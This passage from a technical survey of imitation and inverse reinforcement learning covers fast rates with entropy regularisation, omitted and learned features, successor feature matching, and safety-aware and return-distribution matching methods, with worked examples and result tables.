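The paper's lower bound on demonstrations is σ_E²/ε², so MB-AIL is within a factor of log(rewards) of the best possible. MB-AIL's bound on interaction is nearly optimal only when demonstrations are few, because the lower bound on interaction shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows. For discounted linear MDPs, the lower bound on demonstrations matches the bound in the table, but the known lower bound on interaction is d/ε², far below the table's T^2.5 d³/ε².

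### Fast rates with entropy regularisation

For most matching guarantees in the table, a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, so the gap shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a rate of 1/m for a different measure of error. The reward is w·φ, as in the 2004 paper, with a limit on the length of w. The learner knows the dynamics, and its objective includes an entropy bonus with strength β. This bonus gives each w a unique optimal policy, which chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one.

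Let J*(w) be the highest value, including the bonus, that any policy can reach under w. Given the estimate μ̂_E of the expert's feature expectations, the learner minimises

L̂(w) = J*(w) − w·μ̂_E.

The gradient of J*(w) equals the feature expectations of the best policy for w. If the limit on w is not binding, the gradient of L̂ is zero exactly when the learner's feature expectations equal μ̂_E. So this is again feature matching, and the entropy bonus determines which of the matching policies is learned, as in the maximum-entropy method of 2008.

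The theorem concerns the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions, which is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the log ratio of their probabilities under the expert and the learner. With high probability, this divergence exceeds the best achievable in the class by an amount of order d*/(βm). The effective dimension d* measures the noise in the expert's feature totals relative to the curvature of J*. If the environment is deterministic and the expert is optimal for some allowed w when the bonus is included, d* equals βk, where k is the number of features, and the rate becomes k/m.

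Write w* for the weights the learner would find with unlimited data and ŵ for those it finds with m demonstrations. Let Δw = ŵ − w* and Δμ = μ̂_E − μ_E, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of J* at w*, which describes its curvature. The proof goes as follows:

1. The data affect the loss only through the term w·μ̂_E. Sampling noise therefore tilts the loss by −w·Δμ and leaves its curvature unchanged.
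2. Close to w*, the slope of the noiseless loss L changes steadily enough that c · Δw·HΔw ≤ Δw·(∇L(ŵ) − ∇L(w*)), with c = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.
3. Because ŵ minimises the tilted loss, the right side is at most Δw·Δμ.
4. By a version of Cauchy-Schwarz, Δw·Δμ is at most √(Δw·HΔw) · √(Δμ·H⁻¹Δμ). Dividing both sides by √(Δw·HΔw) gives √(Δw·HΔw) ≤ √(Δμ·H⁻¹Δμ)/c.

Where the curvature is large, an error in the feature expectations causes only a small error in the weights. The excess loss is at most Δw·Δμ. Both factors shrink as 1/√m, so their product shrinks as 1/m. The excess loss equals β times the excess KL divergence.

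A single choice between a and b shows the effect. If β = 1 and a is worth r more than b, the best policy with the bonus takes a with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), so an expert who takes a 60% of the time has r = 0.405. If a appears in 65% of the demonstrations, the learner infers r = 0.619. The curvature is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the predicted error in r is 0.05/0.24 = 0.21, close to the actual 0.214. The KL divergence is 0.0054. Halving the sampling error, which takes about four times as many demonstrations, cuts the divergence to a quarter, 0.0013.

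But the difference between the learner's and the expert's feature totals only halves, from 0.05 to 0.025. The fast rate applies to a squared kind of error, while the reward gap under an arbitrary reward in the class still generally falls as 1/√m. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a separate bound of that order for the performance gap. The bound includes a term for the entropy bonus, and a designer can keep this term small by reducing β as the number of demonstrations grows.

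The proof assumes that J* curves in every direction, so no two weight vectors lead to the same policy. The region features in Abbeel and Ng's gridworlds violate this assumption, since adding the same number to all 64 weights changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The proof still works if the learner ignores such directions.

Weak curvature is a more practical problem. In the example, if a is worth 10 more than b, the expert takes b only about once in 22,000 choices and the curvature falls to 0.000045. The theorem requires a minimum number of demonstrations, and this minimum grows as the curvature shrinks. A second version of the theorem drops this minimum but has a larger constant.

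Even if the learner already knows that the expert's weights are close to a given vector, no method can guarantee a squared error in the weights, measured by the curvature as Δw·HΔw, below order βk/m. This lower bound matches the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the environment is deterministic and the expert is optimal for some allowed w.

In a random environment, d* can be larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the noise in the feature totals into one part from the expert's choices and one from chance in the environment. For an expert who fits the model, the first part contributes βk to d* and the second adds to it. Choosing the weights by maximum likelihood would avoid the second part, because transition probabilities cancel in the likelihood. However, maximizing the likelihood is generally not a convex problem when the environment is random, and it is unknown whether any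 efficient method achieves the best rate.

In a deterministic environment, the two approaches give the same answer. Cloning is a special case of entropy-regularised matching in which the candidate rewards are β log π(a | s), one for each candidate policy π. Cloning also achieves the rate k/m if the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities are linear in k features, up to normalisation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend, leaving computation aside, matching when a few features describe the expert's reward but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning when a few features describe the policy but no reward in the class explains it.

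## Where the features come from: from hand-picked lists to learned representations

Matching feature expectations works best when a few features describe the expert's reward, but someone has to find those features. Abbeel and Ng chose theirs by hand, and in 2004 they named automatic feature construction and selection as an important problem for later work, along with rewards that are nonlinear in the features.

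One feature per state-action pair can represent every reward, but the learner then has to copy the expert's whole visit distribution, including zero visits to every state missing from the demonstrations. If one feature covers a whole region, a single visit is evidence about every cell in it. But a short list of features may omit something the expert cares about, and the learner can't detect the omission from the recorded totals.

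### What an omitted feature can cost

Suppose the three-action example has a third feature that the designer didn't record. It is 1 in the final states that a and b lead to, and 0 in the one that c leads to. The mixing expert's totals are then (0.6, 0.4, 1). If the learner matches the first two totals exactly, it also matches the third, because only the 60/40 split between a and b produces them. If the match is only approximate, the error on the third feature can be larger. After four rounds, the projection method was within 0.154 of the expert on the recorded features, but its mixture still took c 36% of the time, so its third total was off by 0.36.

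Another action, d, has recorded features (0.6, 0.4) and an unrecorded third feature of 0. A learner that always takes d matches the recorded totals exactly. If the expert cares only about the third feature, the expert earns 1 and the learner earns 0.

MWAL can go wrong even without d. For the weak expert, who always takes c, it returns an even mix of a and b, which raises the third total from 0 to 1. If the true weights are (0.25, 0.25, −0.5), the expert's choice is optimal and earns 0.1, while the learner earns −0.25.

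Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, bounded this kind of loss. In their model, the learner observes Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix that may drop or combine features. The true weights w* have length 1. The teaching risk ρ is the length of the part of w* that lies in directions A maps to zero. If A simply drops some features, ρ is the length of the weights on the dropped ones. When the learner's observed totals are within ε of the expert's,

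performance gap ≤ ε/σ + ρ · diam.

Here diam is the largest distance between two points in the full feature polytope, and σ measures how much A shrinks the directions it keeps (σ = 1 if A only drops features). Better matching reduces the first term but not the second. For the learner that always takes d, ε is 0, ρ is 1 and diam is 1.41, so the bound is 1.41. The actual loss is 1.

A learner can't compute ρ, because it depends on the true weights. Haug and colleagues assume a teacher who knows these weights and can tell the learner about one more feature at each step, choosing the one that lowers ρ the most.

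They also show that the expert who earns the most reward may not be the best teacher. In their example, the rewards in a row of five cells rise from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right, and the learner observes only whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal expert heads right and alternates between the last two cells. A learner that heads left instead matches the expert on the middle-cell feature but earns exactly the opposite reward. An expert who alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour earns less, but a learner that mistakenly uses the left-hand neighbour instead loses much less reward.

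### Building the list automatically

An early method, from *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a large collection of simple features and joins the relevant ones with a logical "and". In driving, "in the right lane" and "a car is close ahead" could become one feature that is 1 only when both are true, which a weighted sum of the two can't express. A designer can also reuse the reward in any new environment where the simple features are defined.

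In continuous state spaces, the raw state variables make poor features. Suppose a reward is highest in the middle of a track that runs from x = 0 to x = 1. An expert who stays at 0.5 and a learner that spends half its time at each end both have an average x of 0.5. Adding x² as a feature separates them, since its average is 0.25 for the expert and 0.5 for the learner. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses polynomials like this as candidate features, so that matching their expectations also matches moments of the state distribution, such as its mean and variance. It then selects among the candidates using the correlation between feature expectations and trajectory probabilities.

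### Successor features

A neural network can learn features directly from raw states, but the learner then needs an efficient way to keep track of its own totals for all of them. Successor features provide one. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, defined them for a policy π as, in the notation used here,

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ], starting with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

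This vector holds the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. IM-TRPO's vector m(s, a) is the same quantity. The calculation that gave w·μ(π) for the value of a policy also gives the action value Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a) for any reward w·φ. Barreto and colleagues wanted to reuse experience between tasks. When only the reward changes, a learner can evaluate its old policies on the new task by replacing w.

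Successor features satisfy a recursive equation,

ψ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ E[ ψ(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action π takes there. A network can therefore learn ψ from single transitions, by reducing the difference between the two sides. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the same for action values, with the reward in place of φ(s).

Averaging ψ over the start states and the policy's first actions gives μ(π). In the two-state example, γ = 0.5, the one feature is 1 in s and 0 in e, and the policy stays in s with probability 2/3. Leaving gives ψ = 1, and staying gives ψ = 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. The average, weighted by the action probabilities, is 1.5, the number of discounted visits to s calculated earlier.

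The 2016 policy gradient needs the action values for the current worst-case reward, and successor features supply them as w·ψ. With w = μ_E − μ(π_θ), the gradient of the matching error becomes

∇ ½‖μ_E − μ(π_θ)‖₂² = −E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · (w·ψ(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

The reward weights w change after every step, so a network that stored action values for one reward would always be out of date. The successor features depend on the policy but not on w.

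### Matching while learning the features

Jain and colleagues built their algorithm, successor feature matching (SFM), on this gradient. It repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and add its transitions to a store of past experience.
2. Recalculate the expert's totals with the current features, as a moving average.
3. Update the network for ψ using the recursive equation.
4. Estimate the learner's totals, and set w to the expert's totals minus the learner's.
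5. Adjust the policy to increase w·ψ on states drawn from the store.
6. Update the network that computes the features φ.

Step 5 uses stored states instead of the current policy's own discounted visits, so it only approximates the gradient above.

Step 4 also uses old data. Write f(s) for the average of ψ(s, a) over the policy's actions in s. Along any trajectory,

f(s₀) = [f(s₀) − γf(s₁)] + γ[f(s₁) − γf(s₂)] + …,

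because everything after f(s₀) cancels. Averaging f(s) − γf(s′) over stored transitions and dividing by 1−γ therefore gives μ(π), whichever policies produced the data. This requires giving a transition t steps into an episode a weight of γᵗ, a step missing from the printed algorithm. Uniform sampling from long episodes would give something closer to the learner's totals from a typical visited state than from the start. The difference may be small for a robot that repeats the same motion throughout.

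If the features depend only on the state, the learner doesn't need to see the expert's actions, so it could learn from video or motion capture. But if the reward depends on more than the state, matching these features doesn't guarantee that the learner will earn as much reward as the expert. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, points out that two agents can visit the same states without making the same transitions. For example, an agent that circles a ring of cells clockwise from a random start visits each cell as often as one that circles anticlockwise.

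### Ten tasks, one demonstration

Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots. Each task came with one demonstration by an agent trained on the true reward. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so a method couldn't gain by prolonging an episode. The researchers trained each method for a million steps with ten random seeds.

Two of the baselines, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, used the expert's actions. IQ-Learn learns action values without an adversary. The other three baselines used only the expert's states and trained an adversary. OPOLO also predicts the expert's actions, GAIfO is a version of GAIL that classifies pairs of successive states, and MM is a state-only form of moment matching. The table averages the published scores for each robot. The highest possible score is 1,000.

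| Method | Sees expert's actions | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4) | Walker (4) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Yes | 224 | 168 | 67 | 139 |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | 4 | 240 | 63 | 122 |
| OPOLO | No | 833 | 315 | 801 | 613 |
| MM | No | 839 | 630 | 511 | 624 |
| GAIfO | No | 831 | 564 | 709 | 676 |
| SFM | No | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |

SFM's lead came mostly from the quadruped, and on the cheetah SFM was slightly behind all three adversarial methods. SFM also depended less than GAIfO and MM on the quality of the policy optimiser. When Jain and colleagues replaced TD7, a recent reinforcement learning algorithm, with the older and weaker TD3, SFM's average fell only from 810 to 793, while GAIfO's fell from 676 to 562 and MM's from 624 to 420. They wrote their own versions of GAIfO and MM, and their MM used the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of a difference between averages,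 so the experiment doesn't compare SFM with moment matching in its original form.

They also compared six ways of obtaining the features:

| Features | Training objective | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | Predict the next state from the features and action | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| Adversarial | Separate the learner's states from the expert's | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |
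| Autoencoder | Reconstruct the state | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Inverse dynamics | Predict the action between two states | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Random | None | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
| Hilbert | Make distances reflect travel time between states | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |

SFM's scores in the first table use forward-dynamics features, which were the best of the six on the same ten tasks. Identifying them required the true reward. With inverse-dynamics, random or Hilbert features, SFM would have finished behind all three adversarial baselines. Inverse-dynamics features did best on the walker and worst on the quadruped, so a designer can't assume features that work on one robot will work on another.

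### What the guarantee covers when the features are learned

For fixed features, the old bound still applies to every reward the features can express. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that, without privileged information, it is generally impossible to ensure that the features can express the expert's reward. They expect features that distinguish many different behaviours to be rich enough to do so, and they take their scores as support for this.

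On a new task, the designer sees the matching error but not the score. A small error could mean that the learner behaves like the expert, or that the features don't capture how the two differ. If a network gives every state the same features, every policy matches the expert perfectly. A designer can read through 15 driving features and notice that pedestrians are missing, but can't easily check the 128 outputs of SFM's feature network for similar omissions.

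Even features that retain all the information about a state may not be enough, because the reward also has to be linear in them. On the track from 0 to 1, the feature x identifies the state completely, but a reward linear in x can't be higher in the middle than at both ends.

### Keeping learned features diverse

Behavioural foundation models face the same problem. They train on data without rewards and then return a policy for any reward of the form z·φ, where z is a task vector that the user supplies or infers. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still calls feature quality a critical bottleneck, because successor features can't express rewards outside their linear span.

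Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues found in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) that training can shrink this span. They trained features to predict the next state's features, which a network can do perfectly by setting every feature to zero. Standard safeguards prevented a complete collapse, but the features of different states still grew more alike during training. SFM's forward model has to predict the next state itself, which it can't do from constant features.

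Their remedy adds the penalty ‖E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when each feature has an average square of 1 and the product of any two different features averages zero. Even a weight of 0.01 on it stopped the features from growing alike. The resulting policies matched or beat those from more complicated methods, and they still worked when the training data covered little of the environment, where earlier methods did poorly. The tests gave the learner a reward instead of demonstrations, so they support the diagnosis but don't measure how the problem affects feature matching.

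A diverse set of features can still be too coarse. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes "reward blurring", in which a linear task vector loses spatial detail. Its remedy is to make the finer features depend on the coarser part of the task description, which makes the encoding nonlinear.

Other recent methods keep the learned representation but drop the linear reward. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first uses a small set of randomly generated states to learn a representation that reflects how states lead to one another, then minimises the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's states in that representation. This distance is the largest difference between the learner's and the expert's averages on any test function that changes gradually, so it covers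 many nonlinear rewards. The learner reached expert-level performance from one or a few demonstrations that recorded states but not actions, but the method again requires training an adversary.

*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) avoids the adversary by rewarding the learner for staying close to its nearest expert neighbours in a learned representation. On its own, this reward doesn't ensure that feature expectations match, since a learner could earn it by staying near one dense cluster of expert states.

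Theoretical work has so far assumed known features. Even *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the source of Moulin, Neu and Viano's bounds, requires the designer to supply the feature map.

### Imitation from pretrained features

SFM learns new features for every task. In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (2024), Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues instead used a pretrained behavioural foundation model. The model already contains a policy for each task vector z, so feature matching only has to find the z whose policy has feature totals close to the expert's. They reported that the model could imitate almost instantly from a few demonstrations, without further reinforcement learning. It matched and often surpassed earlier methods in their tests.

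The pretrained successor features describe the environment in which the data were collected. If a robot's joints wear or the floor becomes slippery, the same policy produces different feature totals. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, studied this problem for a version that picks z by comparing actions instead of feature totals. They left the pretrained model unchanged and chose the z that does best under the worst change in the dynamics within a set limit. On three simulated robots, this did much better than the standard way of choosing z when the dynamics changed, and it remained competitive when they didn't.

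Their analysis also shows how quickly small changes can accumulate. If each transition distribution changes by at most ε′, measured as half the sum of absolute differences, the expert's distribution over states can change by up to γε′/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 0.01, this limit is 0.99, close to the largest possible change of 1.

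## What equal averages do not guarantee: risk and safety limits

Even if the features capture everything the expert cares about, two policies with the same feature expectations can differ in risk, because feature expectations are averages. Suppose a feature counts the parcels a robot delivers. One policy always delivers 5, and another delivers 0 or 10 with equal chance. Both have a feature expectation of 5, so they earn the same average reward whatever weight the feature is given. But if delivering nothing is a disaster, the second policy is riskier because it delivers nothing half the time.

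A mixed policy can match the expert's average even when none of the policies in the mix behaves like the expert. If the expert always delivers 5, a learner can match that average exactly by tossing a fair coin to choose between a policy that always delivers 0 and one that always delivers 10.

Converting a mixture into a stationary policy preserves the average return but can change its variance. In the two-state example from the section on linear programming, suppose each visit to s gives a reward of 1. Half of the mixture's runs then have a return of 2 and half have a return of 1, so the variance is 0.25. The stationary policy has the same average return, 1.5, but a variance of 0.15.

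### Safety as a limit on a probability

Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, showed that feature matching can produce an unsafe policy from safe demonstrations. Their agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid that contains some unsafe cells, and it moves at random 20% of the time. Four features measure closeness to the cells with the highest and lowest rewards. The expert's policy, which is optimal for the true reward, had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The learner received 10,000 demonstrations that all reached the goal safely, but its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

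The demonstrations were all safe, which would not happen by chance with an expert who fails a quarter of the time, so the data described only the expert's successes. Zhou and Li blame this lack of negative examples. The inferred reward was high at the goal but barely distinguished unsafe cells from their neighbours. The tolerance may also have contributed. Their experiments used ε = 10, while a single step in an unsafe cell changes each of the four totals by at most 1, so a policy can pass through an unsafe region and still count as a match.

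They state the safety requirement separately from the reward, in a formal language called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL):

P≤p* [ true U≤64 unsafe ].

This means the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps must be at most p*. A model checker, a program that verifies such statements, computes this probability from the policy and the transition probabilities. If that probability exceeds p*, another program produces a counterexample, a set of unsafe trajectories whose probabilities add up to more than p*.

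Zhou and Li's algorithm, CEGAL, uses the counterexamples' feature totals as examples of what to avoid. It starts with a policy known to be safe, such as staying in the first cell, and a number b that sets the balance between imitation and safety. At first b is 1 and its lower limit is 0. The algorithm learns a policy by ordinary feature matching and then repeats these steps:

1. Check the latest policy with the model checker.
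2. If it is safe and within ε of the expert, return it. If it is safe but farther away, add it to the list of safe policies, raise the lower limit to the current b, and reset b to 1.
3. If it is unsafe, store its counterexample and move b halfway towards the lower limit. If b is already almost there, stop and return the listed policy closest to the expert.
4. Choose the weights w that maximise b times the expert's smallest lead over the safe policies, plus 1−b times the safe policies' smallest lead over the counterexamples. Then call the planner with w.

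If the model of the environment is correct, the learned policy meets the safety requirement and is at least as close to the expert as the initial safe policy. It may still perform poorly, because the initial policy may do nothing useful.

On the grid, CEGAL reduced the chance of entering an unsafe cell to 19.0% when the limit was 20%, and to 4.2% when it was 5%. Zhou and Li also tested it on two standard control tasks, each with 2,000 safe demonstrations. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, and a run is unsafe if the pole leans too far while the cart is off-centre on the same side. In mountain car, the agent has 66 steps to drive out of a valley and must obey speed limits near the edges. The table gives some of their results.

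| Task | Policy | Chance of violation | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (more steps are better) | Feature matching | 49.1% | 165 |
| | Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |
| | CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| | CEGAL, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| | CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Mountain car (fewer steps are better) | Feature matching | 69.2% | 54 |
| | CEGAL, limit 50% | 47.2% | 55 |
| | CEGAL, limit 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
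| | CEGAL, limit 20% | 4.9% | Never arrives |

Every CEGAL policy met its safety limit, and tight limits reduced performance. But in cart-pole, the policy found with the 10% limit balances the pole for longer than the one found with the 30% limit. It also satisfies the 30% limit, so the search doesn't reliably find the best safe policy. The percentages for these two tasks come from models that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the simulators.

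*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) extends the method to several agents. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) uses counterexamples in reinforcement learning, without an expert to imitate.

### Matching the whole distribution of returns

A limit on one kind of event doesn't describe an expert's general attitude to risk. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) extends GAIL to make the learner also do at least as well as the expert on risk. It measures risk by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction α of runs.

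Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, object that the average and one CVaR leave out most of the return distribution. For example, a policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal chance has a mean of 5 and a CVaR of 0 at α = 50%. A policy that earns 0 half the time, 5 a quarter of the time and 15 a quarter of the time has the same mean and CVaR.

They propose matching the entire distribution of the return, mostly in settings where the learner knows the reward. This differs from the 2004 problem because the learner already knows what the expert values and has to find out how much risk the expert accepts in pursuing it.

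Their measure of mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions,

W = ∫ |F_E(x) − F_π(x)| dx,

where F(x) is the probability that the return is at most x. It equals the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The policy that delivers 0 or 10 parcels is at a distance of 5 from the one that always delivers 5, because every outcome has to move by 5.

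If W is at most ε, the two means differ by at most ε and the CVaRs by at most ε/α. With T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the variances differ by at most 4Tε. W can still be small when the learner has rare disasters. For example, if the expert always earns 50 and the learner earns 50 except for a 2% chance of earning 0, W is only 1. Unsafe events that don't affect the reward have no effect on W.

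Total variation is a stricter measure that compares the probability of each exact return. It can require a number of demonstrations exponential in T, because every trajectory may have a different return.

### Why the policy has to remember past reward

In Lazzati and Metelli's three-step example, the agent first moves at random to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. Both lead to a final state, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The expert takes the rewarding action only after missing the first reward, so its total reward is always 1.

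A policy that depends only on the current state and step can't do this. If it takes each final action half the time, it visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does, so it matches the expert's average for every possible feature of states and actions. But it earns 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter of the time. Its Wasserstein distance from the expert is 0.5, and no other policy without memory gets closer.

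Remembering the reward collected so far is enough for the learner to match the expert's distribution of returns. In each state at each step, the learner can average the expert's action probabilities over all histories with the same running total of reward. By induction over the steps, the joint distribution of state and running total stays equal to the expert's, so the distribution of the final return does too.

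Every possible history may have a different total reward, so Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of θ. Over T steps, this leaves about T/θ possible totals and adds at most Tθ to the Wasserstein distance. With 100 states, 20 steps and θ = 0.05, the learner has to distinguish about 40,000 combinations of state and total instead of just 100 states.

They give two algorithms, RS-BC and RS-KT. RS-BC is behavioural cloning with the rounded total added to the state. RS-KT, which needs the transition probabilities, first estimates the expert's return distribution from the demonstrations. It then solves a linear program, much like LPAL's, to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate.

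RS-KT needs surprisingly few demonstrations because it estimates only one curve, F_E. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the probability that an estimate from m demonstrations is off by more than τ anywhere along the curve is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). Returns lie between 0 and T, so the area between the true and estimated curves is otherwise at most Tτ. This error counts twice, once in the estimate and once in the choice of policy. Setting τ = ε/(4T) leaves half of ε for rounding and gives

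m ≥ 8T² ln(2/δ) / ε².

The published proof has a 2 in place of the 8, but 8 follows from its own choice of τ. The numbers of states S and actions A don't appear. For T = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough. RS-BC's bound is of order

S T⁶ ln(1/δ) (A + ln(1/δ)) / ε³,

which is over 100 billion for 100 states and four actions. Lazzati and Metelli have no lower bounds for either algorithm, so the true difference may be smaller.

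If the reward is unknown, about SAT³/ε² demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under every possible reward at once. But no known method efficiently finds a policy that matches all these distributions, and such a policy's actions may have to depend on the whole history.

### Experiments on random decision processes

Lazzati and Metelli compared their algorithms with ordinary cloning and MIMIC-MD on 50 random MDPs per setting. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the expert after 10,000 demonstrations, for MDPs with two states and two actions. An expert with memory chooses actions based on the whole history.

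| Setting | RS-BC | RS-KT | Cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, expert with memory | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 20 steps, expert with memory | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 5 steps, expert with memory, θ = 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 5 steps, expert without memory | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Cloning and MIMIC-MD stopped improving when the expert had memory, because their policies have no memory. Cloning did best when the expert had no memory. RS-KT did worse than both older methods when its rounding was too coarse.

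With 300 states, five actions and five steps, RS-BC was still at 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations and cloning at 0.174. RS-KT's estimate of the return distribution was within 0.008, which limits the final error to about twice that, but its linear program was not run at this size, to save time.

These results confirm that memory matters when the expert uses it, but the differences are small. For the five-step tasks, cloning's error of 0.068 is 1.4% of the largest possible return. The experts' use of history was also random, so the tests don't measure how much people's attitudes to risk depend on past reward.

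Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as random and infer its distribution from recorded data. They use first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that, for any amount of reward, the expert be no more likely than the learner to earn that much or less. They argue that a distance between distributions doesn't express the idea that the expert should be better than the learner. But the designer chooses the risk measure for the policy step, by default the CVaR at 5%, so the method doesn't infer the expert's whole attitude to risk from the demonstrations.

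### Writing risk into the features

A designer can add the risk of a known kind of disaster to the feature list if the state records whether that disaster has already happened. A plain count isn't enough, because an average of 0.1 collisions per run could mean one collision in 10% of runs or ten collisions in 1% of them. If the feature is 1 only at the first collision, its expected undiscounted total equals the probability of any collision. Recording whether a collision has occurred only doubles the number of states.

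Zhou and Li's requirement also has a deadline, so the state needs a step counter too. Their 64 cells become 64 × 2 × 65 = 8,320 states. The probability of entering an unsafe cell by the deadline is then a weighted sum of visit counts, with weights that cancel the discounting. LPAL could include the limit p* as one more linear constraint. A single linear program would then find the closest match to the expert among policies that meet the limit, or show that no such policy exists. Like CEGAL, this version of LPAL would need the transition probabilities, and its policy might randomise and depend on the step.

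Learning the limit from demonstrations is harder. If an expert causes no disasters in 3,000 runs, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true probability of disaster is below about 0.1% per run. The matching tolerance also has to be smaller than the probability of disaster that the designer cares about. In the grid experiment, a feature marking the first entry into an unsafe cell would have totaled 0 in every demonstration, so matching it closely would have steered the learner away from those cells. A tolerance of 10 would have made the feature useless, since its total can't exceed 1.

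To match the spread of returns as well as their average, a policy needs a state that includes running totals. If the reward is known, a single total of the reward so far is enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features with unknown weights, the state can include a total for each feature, an extension that Lazzati and Metelli sketch in an appendix. A learner that matches the joint distribution of the k totals also matches the distribution of the return under any fixed weights.

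Their sketch also claims to cover weights that change from step to step, but matching totals isn't enough for that because the totals omit when the agent collected each feature. The version for RS-KT also matches each feature's distribution separately, which doesn't guarantee that the total reward has the same distribution. Suppose the expert's two totals are equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the learner's are equally likely to be (0, 1) or (1, 0). Each feature's distribution matches, but with both weights equal to 1, the expert earns 0 or 2 and the learner always earns 1.

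The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 steps and θ = 0.05, each feature between 0 and 1 has about 400 possible totals, so 15 driving features have about 10³⁹ combinations. Matching only the variance under every fixed weighting requires far fewer extra features (120, one for each square and pairwise product of the 15 totals), but the state still has to include the totals. A neural-network policy could take the totals as 15 additional inputs without listing the combinations, but this approach would lose the linear program's guarantee of finding the best match.
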